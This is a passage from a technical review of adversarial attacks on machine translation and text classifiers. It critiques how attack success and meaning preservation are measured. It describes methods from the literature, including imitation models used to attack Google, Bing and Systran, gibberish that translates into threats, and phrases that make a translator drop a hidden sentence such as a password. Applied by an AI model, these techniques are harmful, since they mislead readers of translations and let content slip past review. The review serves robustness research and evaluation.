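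Michel and colleagues raise this objection themselves. In response, they recomputed source similarity with METEOR, which isn't biased toward shared letters as chrF is. kNN then scored higher than CharSwap in Czech and German, consistent with the objection, but not in French. They also compared the two metrics on kNN pairs alone, and chrF still correlated better with human ratings than METEOR did (0.606 against 0.584).

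The second reply doesn't address all of the objection. A score can rank kNN pairs well among themselves, and CharSwap pairs well among themselves, while scoring every CharSwap pair ten points too high. The average human rating for each type of attack would reveal this error, but correlations within each type would not. chrF was also least reliable on CharSwap pairs, where its correlation with the human ratings was only 0.383. People's ability to read swapped letters easily is stronger support for CharSwap than its chrF scores. The comparison with kNN in Czech and German remains open, since the ranking on source similarity depends on which score is used.

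### Sentence encoders and opposites

An alternative is the cosine similarity between sentence vectors, which usually come from the Universal Sentence Encoder. Morris and colleagues note that such encoders match human judgment better than counts of shared word sequences do. The Universal Sentence Encoder has a correlation of 0.782 with human ratings on a standard benchmark of sentence pairs.

An attack, however, searches for pairs on which the similarity score is wrong. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example with a classifier that predicts whether a second sentence follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". When the second sentence changes from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", the classifier correctly switches from "follows" to "contradicts". But the encoder gives the two versions a similarity of 0.93, so an attack that relies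 on that score would record the switch as a classifier error. Morris calls such inputs second-order adversarial examples because they fool the model that checks whether the meaning was kept.

The reason, according to *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022), is that much of these encoders' training consists of predicting text from its surroundings, and opposites appear in the same surroundings as synonyms. The same problem puts "Oregon" next to "Quebec" in an embedding space.

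Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took news texts that TextFooler had attacked and filled the attacked positions with different kinds of words. Antonyms lowered the encoder's similarity score about as little as synonyms did. Even with random common words, the average score stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, while published attacks often set their threshold at 0.85 or lower. The scores for the different kinds of words overlapped so much that no threshold could separate good replacements from bad ones.

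Morris is more optimistic. He attacked the similarity checkers directly by replacing at least three words with antonyms and counting how often the similarity score stayed above the threshold. He compared this with how often synonym replacements fooled a classifier under the same threshold. The Universal Sentence Encoder did better than BERTScore in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. Synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often as antonym attacks, so he infers that most published adversarial examples are probably real errors by the model under attack.

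That inference assumes that his synonyms, from the lexical database WordNet, preserved the meaning. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that another WordNet-based attack had replaced. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, and 75.4% belonged to a different sense of the word, as when "recommend" in "I highly recommend it" becomes "urge". An automatic tool assigned the senses, so these shares are approximate, but an error rate anywhere near this size would make Morris's ratio much too favourable.

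Checks on single words can be better at catching antonyms if they use suitable word vectors. TextFooler uses "counter-fitted" vectors, which are given extra training to push antonyms apart. Chiang and Lee found that these vectors separate synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly (0.98 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5) but are poor at spotting synonyms for the wrong sense of a word (0.63). Morris and colleagues re-evaluated TextFooler after tightening its thresholds until people agreed that the text kept its meaning, and the word check blocked more attacks than the sentence check. With all the strict rules in place, the attack succeeded on 5.3% of Yelp reviews. Dropping the sentence check raised this to 22.9%, and dropping the word check instead raised it to 74.6%.

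The re-evaluation also covered GeneticAttack, a second attack presented as preserving meaning. People rated it 2.70 on average on the five-point scale, lower than TextFooler's 3.28. Morris and colleagues asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, whereas earlier studies had often asked how "similar" the texts were. A person may well call two sentences similar because they differ by only one word, even if that word reverses the meaning.

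### Perplexity and sentiment

A small rise in perplexity does not show that an attack preserved the input's meaning, although it is sometimes offered as evidence. Cheng and colleagues' non-overlapping attack raised perplexity only from 102 to 114 on one summarisation dataset. Yet one of their examples changes "asia 's leaders" to "lynn 's leaders", which is just as grammatical but refers to different leaders.

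Fluency is also a poor check on the output. Peters and Martins found that as they misspelled more of a French text, NLLB-200 and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English, but the translations got worse. Fluent mistranslations are especially dangerous because a reader who sees only the output has no reason to doubt them.

Cheng and colleagues' sentiment test, in which only 2.2% of the altered sentences changed class, is also easy to pass without keeping the meaning. In one of their keyword examples, President Yeltsin stays at home "nursing a respiratory infection", and the attack changes the quoted phrase to "cops cops respiratory infection". The sentiment is presumably as negative as before. They also don't compare the attack with random replacements, which might leave the sentiment unchanged just as often.

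*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) defines preserved meaning by the task. An edit to an exam question is acceptable if it leaves the right answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to find it. This test would be reasonable for an attack on a sentiment classifier, which has to preserve the sentiment and little else. For a translator, the right answer is the whole translation, so an attack has to preserve details such as names, numbers, negations and tenses.

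### Language models as judges

Attacks published in 2026 still use the older scores. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) measures how much meaning is preserved by the cosine similarity between Universal Sentence Encoder embeddings of the original and altered texts. *LBA* (2026) uses the same measure and also uses GPT-4o as an evaluator, partly to check whether the altered text still belongs to its original class.

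Other papers use a language model to judge whether the meaning has changed. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) does so on the grounds that a check based on BERTScore could miss the replacement of an adjective with its antonym. *perturber* (2026), a tool that rewrites test questions, uses Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether the two texts in each of 313 pairs mean the same thing. It also reports edit distance, because a model may approve two nearly identical texts without detecting any difference. Llama accepted rewrites that changed about half of the surface text, which chrF would have penalised heavily. It also wrongly judged that reorganising a data file changed the message, though this finding rests on very few examples.

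Such judges can agree closely with people on ordinary translations. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash rated translations using the source text but no reference translation. Its ratings had a correlation with native speakers' ratings above 0.86 for French and Indonesian and at least 0.73 for Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. The correlation between human annotators on this type of rating is typically about 0.48. chrF's 0.586 comes from sentences that an attack had damaged, so it is not directly comparable with these figures.

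*Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) explains how a judge that sees a reference can score well on average by rewarding resemblance to it, yet still fail on omissions, negation and names, which can only be checked against the source. Adding the source to the prompt doesn't reliably help, because current judges don't always follow the source when it conflicts with the reference. Such cases may be too rare in ordinary test data to affect the correlation, but an adversarial search can make them common.

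Morris's argument therefore also applies to language models. If the search uses the judge at every step, it will tend to find inputs that the judge gets wrong as well as inputs that the translator gets wrong. One precaution is to run the final check with a different model from the one that guided the search, and to have people read a sample.

Scoring the output also requires choosing which version of the source to use. Peters and Martins gave their automatic measure, COMET, the clean sentence, while Kalikman and colleagues gave theirs the altered one. The clean sentence is better for typos, which might cause errors in the scoring as well as the translation. For word replacements, however, using the clean sentence counts every change of meaning the attacker made as a translation error.

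### Are Transformers harder to attack?

Constraints and measures also help explain why studies seem to disagree about which architecture is more robust. Cheng and colleagues found that their one-keyword attack succeeded 17% less often on a subword Transformer than on their LSTMs, and had to change the input more. They concluded that the Transformer is more robust. Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) reached the same conclusion in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*. Using a keyword attack that changed at most three words per sentence, they succeeded on 27.5% of 200 sentences with an LSTM and 10.5% with a Transformer. One common typo per sentence cut the LSTM's BLEU score by 46% and the Transformer's by 25%.

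Michel and colleagues found that Transformers seem less robust, but only under kNN. The table gives the relative fall in output chrF for the word-based models.

| Attack | Model | Czech | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | LSTM | 25.38 | 25.54 | 25.59 |
| | Transformer | 25.24 | 25.00 | 24.68 |
| CharSwap | LSTM | 24.11 | 24.94 | 23.60 |
| | Transformer | 21.59 | 23.23 | 21.75 |
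| kNN | LSTM | 15.00 | 15.59 | 15.22 |
| | Transformer | 20.74 | 19.97 | 18.59 |

Under the other two attacks, the Transformer loses slightly less in every language, and the subword models show the same pattern. Most of these results therefore agree with Cheng and colleagues, and only the kNN results need an explanation.

Because kNN works in the embedding space of the model under attack, it gives the LSTM and the Transformer different lists of permitted words. If the Transformer's neighbours are less closely related in meaning, its attacker has more freedom. The source scores suggest this, since the kNN inputs for the Transformer were less similar to the originals than those for the LSTM in five of the six comparisons. Adding source similarity to the damage, as the criterion requires, shrinks the Transformer's disadvantage to less than one point for all three subword models. For the word-based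 models, 2.6 to 4.2 points remain, so the looser lists probably don't fully explain the disadvantage.

The attack by Hsieh and colleagues may have the opposite bias. It selects replacements that move the sentence's embedding as little as possible. When they used it on sentiment classifiers, human raters still gave the original label to 68.8% of the texts altered to fool BERT, a Transformer, but to only 52.1% of those altered to fool an LSTM. With two possible labels, 52.1% is close to chance, so many of the LSTM's apparent errors may have been reasonable answers to texts whose sentiment had changed or become unclear. Hsieh and colleagues report no such ratings for translation, but the keyword attack uses the same constraint.

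The goals also differ. A keyword attack succeeds if one chosen word appears in the output, whereas Michel and colleagues measure how much the whole translation deteriorates. A model could keep the chosen word out and still translate badly.

The two studies that favour Transformers did not isolate the architecture either. Cheng and colleagues compared a subword Transformer with word-based LSTMs. In Michel and colleagues' French results, moving the LSTM from words to subwords reduced CharSwap's damage by 3.9 points, twice as much as moving from the word-based LSTM to the word-based Transformer. Hsieh and colleagues trained their own LSTM but downloaded a ready-made Transformer that scored almost ten BLEU points higher on clean text. Michel and colleagues made the fairest comparison of the three because they trained both kinds of model on the same data, and they found only small differences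 outside kNN.

Differences within one architecture can be much larger. Swapped letters hurt M2M-100 nearly as much as they hurt the small OPUS model. But Peters and Martins found that a version of NLLB-200 about the same size as M2M-100, and like it a multilingual encoder-decoder Transformer, was about as robust as the larger NLLB-200. The type of typo matters as well. In English-French translation, swapping two letters in every word lowered the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB's COMET score by about 22 points, while doubling a letter lowered it by fewer than 4.

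*Searching for a Search Method* argues for fixing the constraints when comparing attacks, and the same applies when comparing models. *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (2023) finds modern translators "only slightly vulnerable", while TransFool succeeded on about 70% of sentences against Marian. These results are hard to interpret without knowing which inputs each attack could use and what counted as damage. A fairer test of two architectures would use the same list of replacements for both, drawn from a source outside either model, and have people check the altered sentences.

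## When a keyword attack changes the question

Adding one word to a long sentence hardly lowers its similarity score, and one word can be enough for a keyword attack. In an English-Chinese example from Wu and colleagues, the attacker wants the Chinese word for "sleep" to appear in the output, so the attack puts "sleeping" in the English sentence. The new sentence is translated correctly, and the translation counts as an error only because the evaluation still compares it with the reference translation of the original sentence.

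Removal attacks have the same flaw, since an attack can remove the Chinese word for "work" from the translation by deleting "working" from the English. Wu and colleagues call such successes invalid because the evaluation depends on the altered sentence meaning the same as the original, and the attack does nothing to ensure that.

### The pattern in Seq2Sick's examples

Seq2Sick's attacks with the keywords "police arrest" show the same pattern when the summaries are compared with the altered inputs. The altered report on North Korea's food shortages began "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter", and the summary became "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages". This summary is nonsensical, but it is fairly faithful to its nonsensical input. When the altered report about President Yeltsin's infection contained "cops cops", the summary said that he stayed home "after police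 arrest".

Cheng and colleagues say that their attack doesn't simply write the keyword into the source, and in these examples it uses related words instead. But in one of their translation examples, where the keywords were "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits"), the attack changed a caption about two men in swim trunks to include the word "dog".

A successful attack can also be partly valid. The summary of the altered report on the Congolese rebels said that Nordic police had made arrests in Congo. The "nordic detectives" in the input justify the word "police", but the input doesn't mention any arrests.

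Sadrizadeh and colleagues noticed in 2023 that Seq2Sick's changes were closely related to the keyword, and presented their own changes as subtler. But nothing in their method stops it from writing "war" in English to get the French "guerre". It succeeded 99% of the time on that keyword, and some of those successes may have the same flaw.

### The audit

Wu and colleagues measured the problem by attacking a Transformer on 1,418 English-Chinese sentence pairs from the 2020 WMT news test, with one target word per sentence. They used a bilingual dictionary to identify which successful attacks were invalid. An insertion was invalid if the attack added an equivalent of the target word to an English sentence that had none, and a removal was invalid if the attack removed every equivalent from an English sentence that had at least one.

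The last column below is the success rate multiplied by the share of successes that were not invalid. White-box TextFooler uses gradients to choose which words to replace. Targeted Flips, an attack by Wallace and colleagues, tries to turn one chosen output word into another.

| Goal | Attack | Success rate | Invalid share of successes | Valid successes, as a share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
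| Insert a word | Seq2Sick | 59.17% | 44.22% | 33.0% |
| Insert a word | White-box TextFooler | 0.85% | 25.00% | 0.6% |
| Remove a word | White-box TextFooler | 84.64% | 60.84% | 33.1% |
| Remove a word | Random replacement | 53.89% | 64.05% | 19.4% |
| Remove a word | Targeted Flips | 45.59% | 67.71% | 14.7% |

Random replacement is a useful control. It replaces 30% of the tokens without regard to the target, so it should replace the source word in roughly 30% of sentences. Its invalid successes make up a similar share, 34.5% of all sentences. An attack can therefore get a respectable removal rate by replacing the right word by accident, though random replacement never produced an insertion.

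The audit can err in both directions. It misses the use of "detectives" to produce "police" unless the dictionary pairs the two words, and it doesn't check for changes of meaning elsewhere in the sentence. But suppose an attack replaces "helps" with "aids" and the translator then outputs "arrests". This is a real error, but the audit would count it as invalid if "aids" were missing from the dictionary. So the 33% for Seq2Sick is best read as a rough estimate.

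### Banning the target word

Wallace and colleagues had seen part of the problem in 2020. They tested Targeted Flips by trying to turn a word in a German translation into its antonym. They noted in a footnote that the attack could do this by inserting the antonym's translation into the English source, so they barred it from using the target word or any of its synonyms in the English and German versions of WordNet.

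This stops the crudest insertions, but a list of synonyms leaves out words that are related in other ways. A synonym list for "arrest" would probably include "apprehended", but one for "police" might well omit "detectives", because a detective is a kind of police officer and the two words are not synonyms.

The ban also restricts only the words that an attack may add. Suppose an attacker wants to turn "traurig" ("sad") into "froh" ("happy"). The ban keeps "happy" and "glad" out of the English, but the attack may still delete "sad". A correct German translation then need not contain "traurig", so the attack has completed half of its task without any translation error. When Wu and colleagues ran Targeted Flips in its original configuration and counted only whether the old word disappeared, it had the highest invalid share of all the attacks.

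Ebrahimi and colleagues' ban on real words has the same gap, because an attack can still misspell the source word. One of their attacks tried to remove a woman's name from a translation by changing "Auguste" to "Afuiguste" in the German, and "Augustine" in the English output became "Rutgers".

### Freezing the source word

Wu and colleagues propose a stricter setting, which drops insertion and keeps only removal. The attacker picks a word $z$ in the source sentence. Let $F$ be the positions that $z$ occupies and $Z$ the set of all its translations in the dictionary. An altered sentence $x'$ counts as a success if

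$$x'_i = x_i \;\text{ for every } i \in F, \qquad \text{no item of } Z \text{ occurs in } f(x'),$$

and $x'$ is a fluent and meaningful sentence.

In the policeman sentence, the attack could change anything except "helps". It would succeed if the German translation contained neither "hilft" nor any other listed translation of "help". Because "helps" is still in the English, leaving it untranslated should be an error.

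The attack has to remove every listed translation because a word can have several correct ones. In Chinese, "working" is 工作 when it means doing a job and 作用 when it means having an effect. If the attack changes the context so that 作用 is correct, a translation without 工作 is not a mistake. The fluency rule has a similar purpose, because "working" may have no definite meaning in a jumble of unrelated words, and then no translation of it is clearly wrong.

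The setting needs no reference translations, so researchers can run it on any English text for which they have a dictionary. However, it doesn't cover an attacker who wants "verhaftet" to appear. Researchers studying insertion would still need a ban, and the bilingual dictionary from the audit would be a better basis for it than a list of synonyms.

### How TWGA searches

Wu and colleagues also designed an attack for this setting, the Targeted Word Gradient adversarial Attack (TWGA). It adapts GBDA, which Guo and colleagues designed to attack text classifiers. GBDA optimises a probability distribution over sentences instead of a single sentence.

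TWGA keeps a table $P$ with one row for each input token and one column for each vocabulary item. For a 36-token sentence and the English vocabulary of about 48,000 items, the table has 1.7 million entries. Each row starts with a positive value $\epsilon$ for the original token and zeros everywhere else. The rows for the frozen word never change.

To turn a row into probabilities, the attack adds random noise to each entry and applies a softmax:

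$$\Gamma_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\big((P_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{v} \exp\big((P_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/\tau\big)}$$

The noise $g_{i,j}$ comes from the Gumbel distribution, and the whole step is called Gumbel-softmax. Suppose a row has only three entries, with invented values: 4 for "protesters", 2 for "strangers" and 0 for "piano". Their ordinary softmax probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If the noise is 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3, the totals are 4.2, 3.5 and −0.3, and "protesters" stays first. If the noise is −0.5, 2.1 and 0.4, the totals are 3.5, 4.1 and 0.4, and "strangers" comes first. With Gumbel noise, each word comes first with exactly its softmax probability, so adding the noise amounts to drawing a word at random with those probabilities.

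The temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights in each row are. At a low temperature, one word gets nearly all the weight, so the row is close to representing a single real word. Every step is smooth, so the attack can still compute how a small change to the table would affect the loss. In GBDA, the model receives the weighted average of the word embeddings instead of a single word's embedding.

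He and Glass's relaxed inputs stopped working once rounded to real words. TWGA must also choose real words at the end, but it optimises its table over many random draws, so its result depends less on one exact mixture of embeddings.

The attack loss pushes the forbidden translations down. Let $H$ be the set of tokens that make up the translations in $Z$, and $\theta$ the logits at one decoding step. The loss at that step is

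$$L_{\text{mar}} = \sum_{h \in H} \max\Big(\theta_h - \max_{t \notin H} \theta_t + \mu,\; 0\Big)$$

Suppose "hilft" has a logit of 7, "unterstützt" (supports) has 4, the best permitted word has 5 and the margin $\mu$ is 1. Then "hilft" contributes 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 to the loss, while "unterstützt" contributes nothing because it already trails the best permitted word by the full margin. TWGA sums this loss over all decoding steps because a forbidden word must not appear at any of them, whereas Seq2Sick's keyword loss uses only the easiest position because a keyword has to appear just once.

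Two language models with GPT-2's architecture supply the fluency penalty. One predicts each token from the tokens before it, and the other reads from right to left and predicts each token from those after it. With $L_{\text{adv}}$ for the summed margin loss, $k$ for the number of translations in $Z$, and $L_{\rightarrow}$ and $L_{\leftarrow}$ for the two models' negative log-probabilities, the attack minimises the expected value of

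$$\frac{1}{k} L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_1 L_{\rightarrow} + \lambda_2 L_{\leftarrow}$$

over the random noise. TWGA leaves out Guo and colleagues' BERTScore penalty, so apart from the frozen word it has no explicit reason to keep the original meaning.

After optimisation, TWGA draws fresh noise and takes the most probable token in each row it may change. Each new token must match the old one in capitalisation and in whether it is a word fragment that continues into the next token. The attack stops if the resulting output contains no dictionary translation of $z$. Otherwise it draws new noise and tries again, up to 100 times.

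### Results under the stricter rules

For the main test, Wu and colleagues chose up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs per sentence and kept those that the model had translated with a dictionary equivalent. This gave 2,311 cases for an LSTM and 2,263 for a Transformer, both trained on the same 31 million sentence pairs. All the attacks had to leave the source word unchanged. They turned Seq2Sick into a removal attack by reversing the sign of its objective.

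| Attack | Success, LSTM | Success, Transformer | Share of tokens changed, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWGA | 82.82% | 72.91% | 12.15% |
| Seq2Sick, adapted | 57.68% | 47.19% | 14.62% |
| Targeted Flips | 33.85% | 34.47% | 6.85% |
| White-box TextFooler | 45.05% | 32.79% | 7.82% |
| Random replacement | 14.85% | 10.60% | 32.05% |

TWGA also used fewer queries, about 30 per example on the Transformer compared with 264 for Seq2Sick. On a larger set of 53,834 cases from web text, its success rate on the Transformer fell to 57.87%, and Seq2Sick's fell to 42.44%. These sentences were shorter, which may have left the attacks fewer words to change.

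The results for Targeted Flips show why subtracting invalid successes from an attack's old success rate does not tell us how often it would succeed under better rules. In the audit, only 14.7% of sentences had a valid success, but the attack succeeded on 34.47% when the source word was frozen. The two sets of target words differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a search that stops at its first success will return an invalid one whenever that is easier to find, and may find a valid one if invalid ones are ruled out.

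The fluency rule is weaker in practice than as stated, because TWGA applies it only as a penalty and its final check covers only the forbidden translations. Wu and colleagues had people rate altered versions of 100 sentences on which all the attacks they compared had succeeded. The raters judged 6% of TWGA's sentences meaningless, 60% mediocre and 34% meaningful. Wu and colleagues stress that 94% were not meaningless, but their definition requires a meaningful sentence. If the 34% held for all of TWGA's successes on the Transformer, its success rate would fall from 73% to about 25%. The same calculation gives Seq2Sick about 10%, so TWGA would still lead.

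### What the dictionary leaves out

The test counts an error when every listed translation disappears, which is right only if the list is complete. The dictionary was the *Chinese-English Translation Lexicon Version 3.0* (Huang and Graff, 2002). It grew out of a word list that the Linguistic Data Consortium had built by quickly soliciting entries in 1999 to meet urgent demand.

Even a much larger resource, the multilingual lexical database BabelNet, has serious gaps. Martelli et al. (2025) built *DIBIMT*, a test of how translators handle ambiguous English words in eight languages, by having annotators correct candidate translations from BabelNet. The annotators had to supply 66.4% of the correct translations themselves (53.0% for Chinese), and they rejected almost 60% of BabelNet's candidates as wrong in context.

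At first, 58% of the translators' outputs matched neither the list of good translations nor the list of bad ones. After annotators reviewed unmatched outputs from some of the systems and extended the lists, the unmatched share fell to 38%. Average accuracy rose from 29% to 48%, evidently because many of the unmatched words had been correct. The words in this test are unusually ambiguous, with more than ten meanings on average, so a dictionary should do better on ordinary vocabulary.

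An attack is likely to find these gaps. TWGA's margin loss is satisfied once a word outside the list scores higher than the listed translations, and the strongest competitor of a good translation is often another good translation. If "unterstützt" were missing from the dictionary, the easiest way to remove "hilft" might be to push the model towards "unterstützt". Leaving a word out can also be harmless. Martelli et al. mention translations of "She needed a fix of chocolate" that simply mean "She needed chocolate".

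Tools that test translators for ordinary bugs have the same difficulty. Xie, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation*, examined methods that change part of a sentence and check whether the rest of the translation stays the same. For Google's English-Chinese translations, unrecognised synonyms caused 72.5% of the false alarms in one text-matching method and 88.2% in another. Their alternative links each input word to its corresponding output words, then compares the meanings of the linked parts. This raised the F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, by an average of 29.9% across five earlier methods.

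The same check could replace the dictionary in Wu and colleagues' setting. It would compare what the model wrote for "helps" before and after the attack, so it would accept a synonym that the dictionary doesn't list. But it relies on linking words correctly, which Xie and colleagues say existing word-alignment tools do poorly, and on a measure of meaning that an attack might also fool.

### When a frozen word changes its sense

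Even if an attack leaves a word unchanged, editing the words around it can change its meaning. In "the driver opens the boot", the German for "boot" is "Kofferraum", the luggage compartment of a car. If an attack changes "driver" to "cobbler" and "opens" to "mends", the correct translation becomes "Stiefel", a boot worn on the foot.

Requiring every listed translation to disappear handles this case, because "Stiefel" is also a dictionary translation of "boot" and the attack therefore doesn't count as a success. But the rule also excludes real errors of the same kind. Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2020), in *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks*, searched for such errors by adding or replacing a single adjective and leaving the ambiguous noun in place. In a sentence about a driver who was delivering flowers and opened "the boot",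 changing the phrase to "the large boot" made a Transformer translate "boot" as "Stiefel" instead of "Kofferraum". This is plainly a mistranslation, but Wu and colleagues' test would record a failed attack.

Emelin and colleagues restricted changes to the context much more tightly than TWGA does. When they changed the text next to the ambiguous noun, they used only adjectives they had already seen with that noun in the same sense, and they rejected any sentence whose perplexity rose by more than 20%. Two bilingual judges then decided which sense the noun had. They made errors on 11.23% of the altered sentences and 11.45% of ordinary ones, which is good evidence that the changes had not made the sense harder to recognise. Under these rules, the attack succeeded on 4.62% to 24.39% of samples, depending on the model, the type of text and how the samples were chosen. The attack also had a narrower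 goal than TWGA, since the translation had to switch to one particular wrong sense.

TWGA changes about 12% of the tokens, or four in a sentence of 36, and no rule stops these changes from altering the sense of the frozen word. Idioms are the hardest case. If an attack rewrote the policeman sentence so that he "helps himself to sandwiches", a correct German translation could use "bedient sich", which a dictionary might not list under "help". The sentence would be fluent and still contain "helps", but the test would count the correct translation as an error. The original audit could not detect this because it checks only whether the source word is still there. Wu and colleagues had people rate whether TWGA's sentences were meaningful, but not whether the frozen words were mistranslated, so nobody knows how many of its successes are real translation errors.

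## Forcing or hiding a whole sentence

Deciding whether a translation system has wrongly left out one word takes a good dictionary and sometimes a human judge. The error is much easier to recognise when a whole sentence is missing or when gibberish is translated as a threat. Wallace and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in 2020. They also changed single words in the output and found a phrase that spoils the translation of almost any text it is attached to.

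### Four attacks from one search

All four attacks use the first-order rule to shortlist 50 replacement tokens at each position, then compute the true loss for each and keep the best. They differ only in the loss and the permitted changes. Below, $y$ is the model's translation of the original text $x$, and $x \oplus a$ is $x$ followed by a phrase $a$.

| Attack | Loss to minimise | What the attacker may change |
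|---|---|---|
| Targeted flip | $-\log p(y^*_t \mid y_{<t}, x')$ | A few tokens of the input |
| Malicious nonsense | $-\log p(y \mid x')$ | As many tokens of the input as possible |
| Universal trigger | average of $\log p(y \mid x \oplus a)$ over many texts | Only the added phrase |
| Suffix dropper | average of $-\log p(y \mid x \oplus a)$ over many texts | Only the added phrase |

In a targeted flip, $y^*_t$ is the word the attacker wants at position $t$, which for the policeman sentence could be "verhaftet" in place of "hilft". If the translator gives "verhaftet" a probability of 0.1%, the loss is 6.9, and the search edits the English until the word appears. The edits should be few, and they may not include the target's translation or its synonyms. In one example, editing "grey" in a sentence about "feeling grey" over Hong Kong joining China made Systran write "froh" (happy) instead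 of "grau" (grey). Google was criticised in 2019 after its translator made a similar error without being attacked, turning "sad" into "happy" in a sentence about Hong Kong.

The nonsense attack starts from an actual threat. The attacker records its German translation, then replaces English tokens for as long as the German stays the same. The input is supposed to lose its meaning, whereas attacks usually have to preserve it. Michel and colleagues' criterion would therefore give the attack a lower score the more thoroughly the attacker scrambles the English, because the output hasn't deteriorated and the sum is just the source similarity.

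This is also an easier problem than He and Glass's search for abusive replies, where nobody knew whether a suitable input existed. For a translation model, every German threat has an obvious input, the same threat in English, and the attacker only has to find one that differs from it.

It is less clear how much the attack changes the input's meaning. Wallace and colleagues measured the loss of meaning by the share of tokens changed, which was between 29% and 37%, so most of the original tokens remained. In their example of a bomb threat, stuttered letters surround recognisable pieces of "going", "bomb" and "land", and an English reader could probably guess what was meant. Most papers in this literature credit a translator with robustness if it translates text correctly despite swapped letters, but here the same ability counts as a fault.

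The universal trigger and the suffix dropper add a seven-token phrase, chosen to work on any text, and leave the original text unchanged. Their losses differ only in sign. The trigger makes the original translation improbable, while the dropper keeps it probable, as if nothing had been added, and text after the phrase tends to disappear from the translation too. Because the input still contains all the original words, the output should still contain their translation, so these attacks largely avoid the invalid successes seen in keyword attacks. But the phrase itself is unconstrained, and the published examples are a single German word repeated seven times and a jumble of German and English fragments.

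### Reaching commercial systems through an imitation

All four losses need gradients, so Wallace and colleagues computed them on their imitations of Google, Bing and Systran. Each imitation was a Transformer trained on one system's translations of about 4.5 million English sentences. They estimated that the data would cost $10, assuming automated use of a free web page. At Google's official rates, it would have cost about $12,800.

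The attacker doesn't need to know how the original system was built. In a simulation with the researchers' own models, a convolutional network learned to imitate a Transformer, which has a different architecture, using text from another domain. The imitation scored 33.8 BLEU on the test set, compared with the Transformer's 34.6. The two models' outputs had a BLEU score of 63.2 with each other, which made them about as similar as the outputs of two Transformers trained on identical data from different random starting points, which scored 62.1.

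The table shows results for the two attacks tested on all three commercial systems, as of April 2020. The transfer rate is the share of successful attacks on the imitation that also worked on the commercial system. Multiplying it by the success rate on the imitation gives the share of all inputs on which the attack fooled the commercial system.

| Attack | System | Success on imitation | Transfer rate | Success on original, all inputs |
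|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flip | Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19% |
| | Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 10% |
| | Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 18% |
| Malicious nonsense | Google | 88.0% | 17.5% | 15% |
| | Bing | 90.5% | 14.5% | 13% |
| | Systran | 91.0% | 11.0% | 10% |

Training the imitation roughly doubled the rate at which attacks transferred to Google. When they attacked an ordinary Transformer trained on public data instead, only 8.8% of the successful inputs transferred.

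With a 19% success rate, an attacker who has to corrupt one particular sentence will usually fail. If the attacker can try ten sentences and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one flip works is about 88%.

The 200 test inputs were ordinary news sentences, so the nonsense rates measure how often the attack could garble a sentence without changing its translation, not how often it produced a threat. Changing a single token might be enough to count as a success, although the attack changed around a third of the tokens on average.

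Each universal attack was tested on one system. With the seven-token trigger, Systran's translations scored 5.46 BLEU against its original ones. Seven random tokens left the score at around 60, so the search made a large difference. For comparison, a 25-word translation that stayed intact but gained seven words would score about 77 with BLEU computed the usual way.

The suffix dropper made Bing omit both the phrase and the message after it in 76 of 100 trials. The trials all used the same phrase with short, simple texts, combining ten encyclopedic openings with ten messages such as "go to the docks at 5". This time the phrase was not compared with random phrases, so it is unclear how much Bing would have dropped anyway.

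### Hiding a sentence behind one word

Anyone who reads the English will notice the suffix dropper's jumble, and so will a simple filter for ungrammatical text. In 2024 Sadrizadeh and colleagues designed NMT-Obfuscator to hide a sentence less conspicuously. The attacker has an innocent sentence $x$ and a fixed second sentence $t$ that should vanish in translation, and looks for a single word $\omega$ to put between them. With $y$ as the translation of $x$ alone, the problem is

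$$\min_{\omega \in V} \; -\log p(y \mid x \oplus \omega \oplus t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{LM}(x \oplus \omega \oplus t) < \beta$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary and $L_{LM}$ is the language model's average negative log-probability per token. The loss is essentially the suffix dropper's, for one pair of sentences instead of many. The content constraint is about as strict as it could be, since every word except one is fixed.

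In one example, a common conjunction joins a news item about the NSA's website being down to a second sentence containing a password and a request not to share it. The French translation includes all the news about the outage but omits the password. The English is grammatical, although a password is out of place at the end of a news item.

They tested five such second sentences on English news text and compared the attack with a version of the suffix dropper that searched for a new phrase for every pair.

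| Target model | Success, NMT-Obfuscator | Success, suffix dropper | Perplexity, NMT-Obfuscator | Perplexity, suffix dropper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marian, French | 76% | 75% | 105 | 194 |
| Marian, German | 50% | 52% | 93 | 162 |
| mBART50, French | 71% | 71% | 97 | 187 |

So the more fluent attack succeeds almost as often as the less fluent one. But the table doesn't show how fluent the text is in absolute terms, because it gives no perplexity for the two sentences without a joining word, and nobody asked human readers whether the result looked natural.

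There is also no comparison with the plain pair of sentences, or with pairs joined by random words. Some translators may drop the second sentence whenever they receive two at once, whatever stands between them, so it is hard to say how much of the 76% is due to the chosen word. Software that splits a text into sentences and translates each one separately would probably also defeat the password example.

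### Five tokens of tolerance

An attack counts as a success if the new translation is at most five token edits (insertions, deletions or replacements) away from the translation of the first sentence alone. This allows for small differences in wording, but it also means that a short sentence can count as hidden even when it is fully translated. For example, "it's all fake" can be translated into French as "tout est faux", which adds only about four tokens, including the full stop.

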